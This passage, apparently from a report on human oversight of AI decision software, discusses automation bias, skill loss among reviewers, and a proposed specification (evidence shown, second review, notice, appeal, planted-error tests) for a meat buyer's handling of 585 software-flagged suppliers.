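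Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. This could be an argument against planted errors, but a few more false flags would hardly change the reviewer's opinion of the software, since 85% of the buyer's flags are already false. The effect is larger among cleared suppliers. Only about 0.1% of those decisions are wrong, so planting errors in 2% of the files would make the software look about 20 times worse than it is. The buyer should tell reviewers how many of the errors they saw were planted.

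In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the attention, critical thinking and specialist knowledge that oversight requires.

The paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiment. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which the paper describes as initial evidence. Another found that experienced programmers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming code was correct because it passed automated tests. The paper also cites programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of these examples concerns purchasing. They are reasonable evidence that people rely too much on AI while using it, but weaker evidence that reviewers lose skill over the years. Showing that would require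 testing the same people repeatedly without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies but do not test them:

- **Deliberate friction:** Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, or answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Rotation:** Reviewers move between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI.
- **Practice without AI:** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves.
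- **Planted errors:** A reviewer who misses them takes a break, changes tasks or retrains.

The laboratory experiments on automation bias described earlier support only the first. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards whatever the company measures.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge documents when they use a search engine but authorise actions when they use an agent. A harder objection to answer is that some of these skills may no longer be worth keeping. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that companies gain less from skilled human checkers as automated checking improves. If software reads satellite images better than any reviewer, the money for reviewers'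 practice sessions might be better spent on a second program.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that regulations require human oversight now and that systems flexible enough to be useful will always fail sometimes. Neither point shows that human practice is the cheapest protection. The objection is convincing for reading images but not for finding out whether a farmer had a permit or whether a factory's records are honest, because software can't yet replace asking people. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore have its reviewers practise interviews and document checks. The buyer can also postpone suspensions when the software breaks down, an option that an aircraft pilot doesn't have.

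### A specification for supplier disqualification

The meat buyer could use the following rules for its 585 flags, assuming they arrive over a year. Few corporate suppliers have a legal right to notice or an appeal, so the buyer itself has to grant them both.

| Element | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The reviewer sees the date and coordinates of the clearing, the land title, recent purchases and any permit. She records what they show before she sees the score. | Laboratory evidence for answering first; judgement on which documents to show |
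| Authority | She can reject a flag, request documents or order a visit without her manager's consent. | Judgement |
| Workload limit | She handles at most four files a day and has no speed target. | Airport evidence that a heavy workload reduces detection; judgement on the number |
| Second review | A suspension needs the approval of two reviewers who work separately. | Arithmetic, if their mistakes are independent |
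| Recorded reasons | Each reviewer names the document that decided the case and the evidence that would have changed her mind. | Judgement |
| Notice | The supplier receives the evidence, an explanation of the software's role and 14 days to reply before the suspension takes effect. | Judgement |
| Appeal | Someone who took no part in the decision, and does not report to anyone who did, considers the file and any new evidence. | Judgement |
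| Tests | The buyer combines planted cases with later checks of real ones. | Airport evidence for planted cases; judgement on the schedule |

The evidence for a workload limit comes from airport baggage screening. EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Because reading land titles is very different from screening bags, the limit of four files is a guess, which leaves time for telephone calls. At that pace, the first review of all 585 flags would take about 146 working days.

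The second review is there because a single careful reviewer would leave 180 suspensions, 99 of them wrong. A second reviewer who was equally careful and made independent mistakes would overturn about 79 of the wrong suspensions and eight of the 81 correct ones. That would leave 93 suspensions, 20 of them wrong. With the earlier figures for losses and a cost of €2,000 per review, the net gain is about €2 million. The gain would be much smaller if both reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. The buyer should mix in some files that the first reviewer rejected, so that the second reviewer cannot guess the earlier decision.

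The 14-day notice period is a compromise, since a violator can use the time to hide evidence. If workers are in immediate danger, the buyer should contact the authorities without waiting for the supplier's reply.

The test schedule could look like this:

- **Throughout the year:** 50 planted false flags and 50 confirmed violations, spread across the reviewers.
- **Every month:** a look at review times and appeals, to choose files for a closer reading.
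- **Every six months:** ten files for each reviewer to investigate without the software.
- **Once a year:** visits to 40 suspended suppliers and 45 that the reviewers let off, by inspectors who do not know the decisions.

The 100 planted cases would make up about 15% of the queue. At the airport maximum of 4%, the buyer would get only about 23 tests a year. If each test takes as long as a careful review, all 100 would cost €200,000. They can show whether the checkpoint works as a whole, but there are too few to rank the reviewers.

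The buyer should decide in advance what counts as failure. It could halt new suspensions if reviewers catch fewer than 35 of the 50 false flags or reject 10 or more of the 50 confirmed violations. A team as good as the careful reviewer in the example would fail the first test by chance about 3% of the time and the second about 2%.

After a failure, the buyer has to find the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* argues that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable and whether the overseer can recognise them and act effectively on them. If the file did not contain the farm's true boundary, the buyer has to change what the screen shows, because more training won't help. If the boundary was there and reviewers overlooked it, they may need practice or fewer files. If they noticed it but approved the suspension anyway, the buyer should ask them what they thought would happen if they said no.
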